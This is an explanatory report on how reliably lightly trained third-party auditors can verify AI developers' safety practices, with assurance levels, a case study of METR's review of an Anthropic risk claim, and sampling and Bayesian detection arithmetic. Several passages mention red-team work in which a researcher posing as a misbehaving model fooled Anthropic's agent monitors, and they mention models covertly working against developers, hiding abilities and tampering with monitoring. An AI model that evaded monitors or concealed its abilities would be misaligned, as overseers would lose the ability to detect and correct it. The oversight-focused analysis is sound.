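# How reliably third-party auditors with limited training can verify AI developers' safety practices

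## Who audits AI developers, and in what ways their training is limited

In an AI safety audit, an outside party examines an AI developer's claims and practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The developers are mostly the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies have policies on how to test a new model for dangerous abilities, who approves its release, and how to guard it against theft and misuse. For years, customers and governments could do little but trust a company's word that it followed its policies. In September 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI systems did things their developers had not intended, executives of six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators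 test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Few people know how to do this work, so much of it may go to people who learned it recently.

### What an audit is

A developer might have a written rule that its safety team must test each model for hacking ability, and a named executive must sign the result, before the model is released. To check whether the developer followed the rule, an auditor asks for the test record, the signature and the release log, compares their dates, and confirms that the released version is the one the team tested. If everything matches, the auditor reports that the developer followed its rule for this release.

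That is a small but complete audit. It is a conformity check, which establishes only whether the developer followed a stated rule. Deciding whether the hacking test was any good requires a separate adequacy judgement, a judgement of whether a safeguard is good enough for the risk it addresses.

The hacking test itself is an evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically put questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses. Some sources use the word more broadly. NPR counts some assessments of a company's safety protocols as evaluations, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal with authors from more than twenty organisations, applies the word to measurements of organisations as well as models. The narrower sense is worth keeping because testing models and assessing companies require different skills.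 Someone can be very good at getting a model to reveal what it can do without ever having reconstructed an approval process from a company's files.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best-known private evaluator. In a statement reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots of pre-release testing and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments.

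Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard, usually based on an audit. Information security has well-established certification schemes, such as ISO 27001, and some leading AI developers already hire conventional security auditors. For risks specific to advanced AI, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against.

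The developer itself, an insurer or a regulator may commission and pay for an audit. Customers, investors, legislators and the public rely on the result without seeing the evidence. Mature audit systems also have an accreditation body, which formally recognises that an audit organisation is competent. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that someone set up an accreditation programme for AI auditors.

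### Who does the work

Specialist non-profits do most of the prominent work. METR, in Berkeley, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, SecureBio on biological risks, and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internal workings. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a field that drew little attention until the summer of 2026, when developers began asking for help.

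OpenAI's choice of partners shows that it still relies heavily on specialists. In November 2026 the company signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will have access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will look at alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and at monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so their work is closer to technical consulting than to an audit, although Goodfire will also publish its findings.

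Commercial evaluators sell testing as a service. EquiStamp is one; Irregular, which evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5, is another.

Governments have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then dealt with. An international network links them with counterparts in Japan, Singapore, Kenya and elsewhere, and some of its members have run joint tests.

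Large consultancies, accounting firms and product-testing companies are new to auditing AI developers. Accenture already has a role at Anthropic. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects existing accounting, auditing and testing firms to be able to move into AI auditing, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage's institute, AVERI, works on audit standards but does not conduct audits.

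### A few hundred people

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that probably a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Among private organisations, they estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK institute was larger than both combined, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. All these figures are approximate.

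The field has grown since. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes hiring from leading PhD programmes and making contractors full-time staff, but gives no new total. The January estimate is therefore probably somewhat low for the end of 2026, though only a very large underestimate would change the conclusion.

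Specialists are also expensive. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year to people who run evaluations. At those rates, a hundred of them would cost $29 million to $50 million a year in pay alone. Kahn reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff for two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year, including all other costs. Developers also compete for the same people, since few combine the technical and governance skills that an audit needs.

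Besides pay, auditors can face high costs for test materials. A client asked EquiStamp to make a well-known hacking test harder by requiring the model to find serious software flaws that nobody has published. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) quotes EquiStamp's chief executive as saying that to build the test responsibly, he would have to buy such flaws on the open market for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

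Funding for audits comes from an unusual mix of sources. METR relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field still needs a viable business model.

Brundage and colleagues concede that existing organisations could not immediately meet demand if every frontier developer asked for the most thorough kind of audit. They think broad coverage at less demanding levels is likely achievable if the field draws on a wider pool of people, including graduate students and academics with some extra training. Limited training becomes a practical question because there are too few experts like those at METR or Apollo. As auditing spreads to consultancies, contractors and newly registered firms, the typical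 auditor will know less about the subject than the typical evaluator does now.

### Little training, little time, few powers

Limited training means too little instruction or supervised practice to recognise the problems the audit is meant to find, so whether an auditor's training is limited depends on the job. An accountant with twenty years' experience of reading company records may be unable to tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was fair, while a new PhD in machine learning may see at once that the test was weak but fail to ask who decided to accept it.

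One of METR's own projects suggests what expertise adds to an audit. For a report on risks at four large developers, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the monitors. METR concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A general audit assistant on the same assignment could have confirmed that the monitoring software was installed and running, which would have been somewhat useful but would not have shown that the software could be beaten.

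Lack of time also limits auditors, including experts. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Brundage and colleagues contrast such short periods with the months that certification takes in aviation and nuclear safety, and think a shortage of time and resources may be the biggest obstacle to rigorous work.

Limited powers are the third thing that people confuse with the other two. An outside evaluator generally sees only what the developer agrees to show. Often this is one connection to the model, shared with other testers and capped in use, so a large test cannot finish in time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing windows and usage caps to that dependence. Time, powers, staff and access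 make up an auditor's investigative capacity, which is what it can use to follow up a suspicion.

The release rule shows why it matters to distinguish limits on training, time and access. Suppose a line in the test record shows that the safety team ran the model with its software tools switched off, so the result understates what the released product can do. A lightly trained auditor reads the line without understanding it. An expert with two days for the whole job never reaches that page. An expert with two months but no right to see the record gets a summary from the developer that omits the line. All three issue a clean report, meaning one that states no significant problem was found, but a training course would have helped only the first auditor.

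Most published complaints about AI evaluation come from experts and concern time and access, so they are weak evidence of how well an auditor with limited training would do with enough time and access. Some of the difficulty also comes from a lack of effective evaluation methods, which more training for auditors would not fix. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems grow more complex.

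### False comfort or useful checking

Some people expect auditors with little training to do harm, because a clean report can lead a hospital to buy the model, an insurer to write the policy, or a legislator to turn to something else. If the auditor could not have recognised the problem, these buyers, insurers and legislators have learned nothing from the report but act as though they have. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI audits could become box-ticking, and they point to financial auditing, where the US oversight body has repeatedly criticised auditors for procedural checks that risk missing systemic problems. The public tends to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud, which auditors do not promise. Brundage and colleagues also say that giving developers broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

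Others argue from the history of ordinary inspection that much of a developer's safety work could be inspected in a similar way, provided the task suits the person. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that a qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than twenty businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. Its inspectors needed to be able to recognise a faulty boiler and have a reason to check it. Brundage and colleagues themselves would let people without accreditation take limited roles in audits. Miles Brundage told Kahn that he imagines teams that combine staff from an audit firm, security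 testers, people from an AI safety non-profit and perhaps an academic.

Auditors with limited training can learn fairly quickly to check some safety practices, such as whether a signature is on file or whether a former employee's account still opens the model's files. It is harder to judge whether a hacking test captured what a model can really do, and experts disagree about this among themselves. Auditors also need definite claims to check, and Brundage and colleagues found that developers had mostly not made claims specific enough for anyone to verify. Lightly trained auditors look most useful where a developer has made precise commitments. The risk of false reassurance is greatest where readers mistake a check of those commitments for a verdict on the developer's safety as a whole.

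### Missed problems and false alarms

An auditor can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm by reporting one that does not exist. Under the release rule, for example, an auditor misses a problem by accepting a signature for an earlier version of the model, and raises a false alarm by reporting that nobody signed when the signature is stored in a different filing system.

Poor training can lead auditors both to miss problems and to raise false alarms. Someone who had learned just enough to fool Anthropic's monitors might have declared them worthless without seeing why a current model would struggle to fool them. Auditors can also easily avoid false alarms by reporting nothing, or miss very little by objecting to everything. A firm that boasts of how many problems it finds should therefore also have to say how many of its findings turned out to be wrong.

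False alarms and missed problems harm different people. A false alarm may delay a release and embarrass the developer, who will complain, and an auditor with a record of false alarms will have more trouble convincing people of the next real problem. A missed problem doesn't hurt the auditor until something goes wrong, and then the public may bear most of the harm. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving developers a structured chance to correct factual errors in draft findings. This should remove many false alarms, because a developer has every reason to produce evidence the auditor could not find, such as a signature. It will do much less about missed problems, because the developer may not know of them either and has little reason to disclose them if it does.

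## Deciding what the audit must establish

An auditor can only confirm or refute a specific claim, and "the company is safe" is too vague. It doesn't specify which harm, which models or what period it covers, or what finding would prove it false. Whoever commissions the audit should settle these points before work starts, because auditors with limited training are unlikely to settle them well during the audit, and a developer that settles them alone can choose claims it already knows to be true.

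### From a vague aim to a testable claim

Suppose the worry is that criminals will use a new model to break into computer systems. The developer addresses this with the release rule already described, which requires the safety team to run a hacking test and an executive to sign the result. A commissioner could turn the rule into the claim that, for every model released between January and June, the team completed the test and the executive signed the result before the release date, which one missing or late signature would refute.

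The word "released" still needs a definition. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions of their models at once, including internal research models, previews for partners and versions tuned for particular customers. An audit can correctly find that the best-known version is well controlled but miss a riskier one. A model that seemed harmless in testing may also become dangerous once the developer changes its settings, such as by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues call these mistakes abstraction errors, meaning that someone treats a sound finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. The claim should therefore list the versions and settings it covers. If the company's own staff use an untested version every day, the commissioner has to decide whether that counts as a release.

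Many real commitments are worse starting points for an audit than this rule. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to keep the risks from their most capable models acceptable. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) cite a clause in which Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain final decisions. No auditor could find a breach of this clause. They suggest replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which name the conditions under which the company must act.

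They also describe how to break a broad commitment into an objective and a list of controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In their invented example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) accurate after release. The controls include two named people who monitor it, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls for each objective.

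A list like this suits auditors with limited training because someone else has already done most of the interpreting. But the company could appoint both monitors, hold every meeting and still have a safety case that is wrong. In the procedure that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company or a firm it hires draws up the controls, so the list may be so undemanding that the company is sure to pass. A specialist should compare the list with the original commitment before general audit staff start work, which is probably a small job compared with the audit itself.

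Homewood and colleagues consider two alternatives to a list of controls. A reviewer can grade the company against each commitment as written, which is cheaper but leaves a lot to interpretation, or grade the maturity of each company process on a five-step scale. Both require more judgement from the reviewer than a list of controls does.

### Who can answer which question

Even one simple rule raises questions of very different difficulty.

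| Question | For the release rule | Main evidence | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | Is there a test record and a signed approval for every release? | Company files and a separate list of releases | General audit staff with short training |
| Did the developer follow the rule? | Did the right executive sign the result for the right version before release? | Release logs, approval emails, interviews | General audit staff, with some technical help |
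| Does the safeguard work? | Would the test expose a model that can hack, and would a bad result stop the release? | Test design, raw results, a repeat of the test | Mostly evaluation specialists |
| Is the safeguard adequate to the risk? | Are the test and the pass mark strict enough, given what attackers could do? | Analysis of threats, past incidents, expert opinion | Specialists in AI and in the particular danger, who may disagree |

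To check that every released model has an approval document, an auditor needs a list of releases from a source such as public announcements or the deployment log, not from the folder of approvals. A model that nobody approved will not be in that folder, so the auditor would miss it.

To learn whether the developer followed its rule, an auditor needs records that staff made as they worked. Homewood and colleagues sort an auditor's sources into structural (such as organisation charts and board minutes), procedural (such as internal reports and approval emails), operational (such as staff interviews) and technical (such as system logs and test results). An organisation chart shows which executive should sign, but the auditor needs approval emails and logs to see who signed and when. Company auditors routinely use such records in other industries, though at an AI developer they may need an engineer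 to explain how to match a version in the test record with the version on sale.

Auditors with limited training can also test some safeguards by trying them. They could ask the developer to try to release a dummy model without a signature, and watch whether the release system blocks it. This would not show whether the executive is ever willing to withhold a signature. Past records help with that only if some model has done badly in the hacking test, since a strict executive and a careless one would both sign after good results. Judging the quality of the test itself is a job for an evaluator, who can tell, for instance, whether the safety team gave the model too few attempts.

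Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons show why judging whether safeguards are adequate takes specialists. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic described software that monitors conversations with its stronger models and blocks dangerous information. It also pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards, that works across a whole range of dangerous questions. A general auditor could confirm that the software is running and that the payments are real. But Anthropic's case that these measures suffice assumes that a non-expert attacker would need the model's help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only briefly would be of little use. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not be confident about this, and an auditor who knows nothing about how people make such weapons could not judge it. Even if experts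 agreed on the size of the risk, which Anthropic put at "very low but not negligible", someone would still have to make the non-technical decision of whether to accept it.

Few organisations have all these skills. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms low on AI expertise and high on experience of compliance reviews, and give evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research the opposite ratings. These ratings are judgements, not measurements of performance, but they support the paper's suggestion that the two kinds of firm work together.

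### How much confidence to ask for

A commissioner must also decide how sure the auditor needs to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, with the auditor getting more time and access at each higher level.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
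| Access | Queries to several versions of one system; a few internal documents and interviews | Partial view of the inner workings of key systems; full safety cases, decision records, staff in several departments | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | In addition, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Sloppy practice; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
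| Cannot detect | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion or tampering with the monitoring | Entirely new methods of evasion |
| Who audits | One evaluation organisation or a small team | Accredited evaluators, with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, with an oversight body | Accredited auditors, subcontractors and probably governments |
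| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable now | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon. They want every frontier developer to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and those with the most advanced models to move up to AAL-2 soon.

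An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and will normally accept an executive's written assurance that the safety team tested every model. AAL-1 is therefore a poor choice for someone who doubts that the developer follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues say that checking whether a developer follows a release rule requires AAL-2, where auditors read the release checklists and decision records themselves and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use.

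AAL-1 is the cheapest level but not the easiest for people with limited training, because much of the work is trying to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, which takes an experienced evaluator. General audit staff will find the checklists and records of AAL-2 more familiar. A commissioner with a team of general auditors should therefore bargain for access to records before asking for more time with the model. The team could not complete an AAL-2 audit alone, because that also involves repeating some of the developer's tests and looking for signs that a model has hidden its abilities. It could do part of one under a lead auditor who has specialists for the rest.

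Outside AI, auditors mostly offer two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The IAASB, the international standard-setter, describes this as high but not absolute assurance in its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). For limited assurance, the auditor runs fewer or different tests, or takes smaller samples. What counts as a serious error is the same at both levels, according to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the British accountancy body ICAEW, so limited assurance leaves a greater chance that such an error remains.

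Limited assurance works well for a listed company's half-year accounts because the auditor already knows the company from its annual audit and double-entry bookkeeping provides built-in cross-checks. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has calculated on a spreadsheet, where questioning managers and comparing figures with earlier years may give the auditor much less comfort. A developer's safety records are probably closer to the spreadsheet, since the practices are new and there is little to compare them with. Because two limited assurance reports can deserve very different degrees of trust, ICAEW advises auditors to describe in plain English what work they did. The word "limited" in AAL-1 does not mean that an engagement meets the accountants' standard. Brundage and colleagues concede that some standards in other fields would not count work at this level as an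 audit.

### "We found no evidence" and "we confirmed"

The wording of an audit's conclusion often shows how much work the auditor did. In a limited-assurance report, the auditor typically writes that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest a serious error. In a reasonable-assurance report, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the company's statement is sound. Brundage and colleagues give similar examples for AI. At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule.

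An auditor who barely looked can truthfully write "We found no evidence that", because the phrase only reports the result of a search. How much readers can rely on it depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed. An auditor who writes "We confirmed that" is asserting that something is true, and others can hold the auditor to that claim if they later find it to be false.

A positively worded finding can still mislead readers about what it covers. An auditor who repeats a weak hacking test and gets the same result has confirmed only that the developer reported the test honestly. If a developer released twelve models and the auditor examined the files for three, the auditor could write "We found no unsigned release" or "We confirmed a signature before release for three of the twelve models." Both describe the same work, but only the second shows that nobody checked the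 other nine. A commissioner can require the second wording in the contract.

The contract should also allow the auditor to report that the evidence was inconclusive. Homewood and colleagues expect reviewers to need this option when a commitment is vague or information is missing. Without it, an inexperienced auditor has to guess between pass and fail, and readers of the final report can't tell that guess from a finding.

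### METR's review of a claim about automated research

METR's spring 2026 review shows how large the gap between a claim and its evidence can be. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The concern is that AI could speed up research so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or that AI systems with dangerous goals could exploit the new technology. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to being able to do all the work involved, and used AI research as an early indicator for other fields.

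Anthropic's automated tests could no longer support this argument. On one of them, a score of 0.6 or lower would have let the company rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The case therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who judged whether the model could replace such a researcher after three months of improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

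For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey questions, and details of how it followed up on the answers, though METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR also used non-public material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2025) also interviewed key employees when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models, but the 2026 review lists no interviews among its evidence.

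METR found that the lowest possible answer to the survey's crucial question was a chance of less than 50% within three months. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have chosen the same answer, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low. Five of the 16 respondents had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and later reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but warned that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never gave a direct answer, and Anthropic had counted that person as a no.

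The argument itself also had a gap. METR pointed out that a model could run every experiment while people still chose the research direction, and that this might dramatically speed up AI progress without full automation.

These faults would have taken quite different skills to find. A careful clerk with the 16 answers and the follow-up notes could have caught the miscounted reply. Someone trained in survey design but with no knowledge of AI would probably have noticed the missing low-probability answers. Finding the gap in the argument would have required an understanding of how AI research works. METR also lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, so it did not look deeply into whether AI research is a good early indicator for other dangerous fields.

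METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence to establish this. Its agreement depended substantially on its own measurements of Opus 4.6, and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had largely automated any risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR could express both views because it graded each major claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. Someone who hears only that METR agrees with Anthropic will think Anthropic's evidence is stronger than METR found it. A team with limited training could not have supported the conclusion this way, because it would have had no measurements of its own.

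The review exists in two versions because Anthropic planned to correct its report. On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic an original review, which covers the report as METR first received it, and an updated review, which assumes the expected corrections. The updated review drops the complaint about the miscounted reply and a minor one about a missing word, "modest", whose absence made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was. Comparing documents can reveal both errors. The objections to the survey's design and to the argument remain in both versions. METR recommends the original. The updated review lists the dropped complaints in an appendix, but a reader who skips it would not learn that Anthropic had miscounted. METR had also published two versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

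Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR wants to replace that with a right to redact only sensitive information. Anthropic redacted nothing from this review. The review ran from 6 March to 27 April and applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR noted that it does not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

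## Estimating the chance that an audit finds a problem

A commissioner can estimate the chance that an audit finds an existing problem from how common the problem is, how many records the auditor examines, and how often the auditor recognises the problem on seeing it. Training mainly affects the last of these. Good values for these quantities are hard to get, but even rough ones show whether a less skilled auditor can compensate by examining more records.

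### From one record to a whole audit

Suppose a developer lets employees open a model's files only after a manager has approved the request. The developer has several thousand approval records, and 5% of them are faulty, for instance because the manager had no authority over those files. An auditor picks 30 records at random.

Write p for the share of faulty records, n for the number the auditor examines, and q for the chance that the auditor recognises a fault on seeing it. The auditor finds a fault in a given record only if the record is faulty and the auditor recognises the fault, which has probability qp. The chance of finding nothing in that record is 1 − qp, and the chance of finding nothing in all n records is (1 − qp)^n. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore:

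1 − (1 − qp)^n

If an experienced auditor recognises 90% of faults, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.955^30, or about 75%. If a lightly trained auditor recognises 30%, their chance is 1 − 0.985^30, or about 36%, and they would need about 92 records to reach 75%. The 90% and 30% recognition rates are illustrative, not measurements of real auditors.

An auditor with a third of the recognition rate has to read roughly three times as many records to have the same chance of finding a problem. This is true whenever qp is small, because that chance then depends almost entirely on the product of n, q and p. Three lightly trained people who read 31 different records each would do about as well as one expert who reads 30, and they may well be cheaper.

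Rare faults are hard for anyone to find this way. If only 1% of the records were faulty, the experienced auditor's chance of finding a fault by checking 30 records would drop to 24%, and reaching 75% would take more than 150 records.

The formula holds only if the auditor draws the records at random from the full set, the set is much larger than the sample, and recognising a fault in one record is independent of recognising it in another. Releases of new models are too few to meet the second condition. If one of twelve releases lacks a signature and the auditor checks three, the sample has a 25% chance of including the faulty one, so the experienced auditor finds it 22.5% of the time and the lightly trained one 7.5%. Checking all twelve raises these figures to 90% and 30%, which are the highest that a larger sample can achieve.

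Inspectors rarely sample at random, often for good reason. Senior managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once estimated that its inspectors see or otherwise assess 5% of a nuclear plant's activities each year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. But the inspectors watch far more emergency generator maintenance than light bulb changes. If they are right about which failures would be serious, they are more likely to catch a serious one than 5% coverage suggests.

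Extra records also take staff time, and the quality of inspections may fall suddenly when an inspectorate is overstretched. *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement* (2026) presents evidence that food-safety monitoring in the United States can break down once local scale passes a threshold that differs between sectors.

### What to believe after reading the report

The formula gives the chance that an auditor finds a problem if one exists. A reader of the audit report wants to know the chance that a problem exists, given what the auditor reported. Bayes' rule converts the first into the second, but it needs a prior, which is the reader's estimate, before the audit, of the chance that a problem exists.

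If 200 of 1,000 developers have the faulty approval records described above, the prior is 20%. The experienced auditor, reading 30 records at each developer, finds the problem at about 150 of the 200 and misses it at 50. If there are no false alarms, the 800 developers without faulty records also get clean reports, so 50 of the 850 clean reports are wrong, about 6%. The lightly trained auditor finds the problem at 73 developers and misses it at 127, so 127 of 927 clean reports are wrong, about 14%.

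In symbols, with a prior of r and a detection rate of D, the chance that a problem remains after a clean report is:

r(1 − D) / [r(1 − D) + (1 − r)]

An audit firm could truthfully advertise that 86% of its lightly trained staff's clean reports are correct, but clearing every developer without opening a file would be correct 80% of the time. The 86% is high mainly because the prior chance of a problem is only 20%. A reader who starts at 50% should still put the chance of a problem at 39% after a clean report from the lightly trained auditor, and at 20% after one from the experienced auditor.

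The chance that a reported problem is real depends partly on how often auditors raise false alarms. Suppose both auditors wrongly report a problem at 10% of the sound developers, which is 80 of them. The experienced auditor then reports 150 real problems and 80 false ones, so about 65% of the reported problems are real. The lightly trained auditor reports the same number of false problems but only 73 real ones, so the share falls to about 48%.

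A finding that is true 48% of the time is still useful, since it more than doubles the reader's initial 20% estimate of a problem. It justifies having a specialist check it before anyone publishes it or delays a release. In this example, the specialist would have to check 153 findings, and would also have to recheck the 847 clean reports to catch the missed problems.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors apply similar reasoning through the audit risk model. Audit risk is the chance that a company's accounts contain a serious error and the auditor approves them anyway. The model splits it into factors:

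audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor then misses it. An auditor can only assess the inherent and control risks, but can lower detection risk by doing more or better work. Auditors often grade these risks as high, medium or low instead of using percentages.

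For the approval records, suppose the inherent risk is 40% and the control risk is 50%, which multiply to give the prior of 20%. A commissioner who will accept an audit risk of 5% needs a detection risk of at most 25%. The experienced auditor achieves this with about 30 records. With the same number, the lightly trained auditor has a detection risk of 64%, so the audit risk is about 13%. These audit risks are slightly lower than the probabilities from Bayes' rule because audit risk is the share of all audits that miss a problem (50 in 1,000 for the experienced auditor), while Bayes' rule gives the share of clean reports that miss one (50 in 850).

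An auditor who doesn't know what can go wrong may set inherent risk too low for the model to be safe to use. If a lightly trained auditor puts it at 10% instead of 40%, inherent and control risk already multiply to 5%, and the auditor appears to meet the target without examining anything. Financial auditing standards guard against this by requiring some direct testing of every significant item, however low the auditor rates the risk. A contract for an AI audit could include the same requirement, which matters more in AI because auditors have few past cases from which to judge inherent risk.

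Auditing standards divide detection risk into sampling risk, where the chosen records do not represent the rest, and non-sampling risk, where the auditor uses the wrong test or misreads the evidence. A larger sample reliably reduces only sampling risk.

### Faults the auditor cannot recognise

An auditor with a 30% recognition rate might overlook faults at random, with a 30% chance of noticing each one, or might always recognise three kinds of fault in ten and never recognise the other seven. A developer's faulty records are likely to share one kind of fault when they stem from one bad habit. In that case, if 5% of the records are faulty, the second kind of auditor's chance of finding the fault in a sample of n records is 0.3 × (1 − 0.95^n). This never exceeds 30%, however many records the auditor checks.

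| Records examined | Experienced auditor (recognises 90%) | Lightly trained auditor who misses at random | Lightly trained auditor who knows only 3 kinds of fault in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 14% | 12% |
| 30 | 75% | 36% | 24% |
| 92 | 99% | 75% | 30% |
| 300 | over 99% | 99% | 30% |

With ten records, the results for the two lightly trained auditors are almost the same. With 92 records, a clean report would leave a 6% chance of a problem if it came from the auditor who misses problems at random, and a 15% chance if it came from the auditor with gaps in knowledge. Short training probably leads to gaps in knowledge more often than to random misses. An auditor who has never learned that switching off a model's software tools weakens a hacking test will overlook this in every test record.

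Adding a second auditor may not help either. Suppose two lightly trained auditors read the same 30 records. If they miss faults at random and independently, at least one of them recognises a given fault 51% of the time, and the chance that they find something rises from 36% to 54%. If they took the same course and know the same three kinds of fault, the chance stays at 24%, the same as for one of them alone. It would rise to 47% if the second had learned three different kinds. A commissioner who can hire two people should therefore look for different backgrounds, as in the mixed teams that Miles Brundage imagines. If two graduates of the same course both find nothing, that is weak evidence that the developer has no problem.

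Restaurant hygiene inspections offer some evidence on how much a new inspector adds. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that in Florida, a new inspector reports 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, even after allowing for differences in strictness. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. They also found that restaurants adjust their compliance to what their inspector cares about, so violations may build up in the areas a regular inspector overlooks.

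### Developers who can steer the audit

Sampling formulas suit a factory batch, where defective parts are as likely to be picked as sound ones. A developer that knows about a fault can try to keep the auditor away from it by suggesting which teams to interview or supplying an incomplete list of records. If the faulty records are not on the list, p is zero for the auditor's purposes, and even a large sample will not find them. The developer can also lower q by making records harder to interpret. Heyes (1994) refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that companies in the United States and elsewhere have reduced the "inspectability" of their activities to environmental inspectors.

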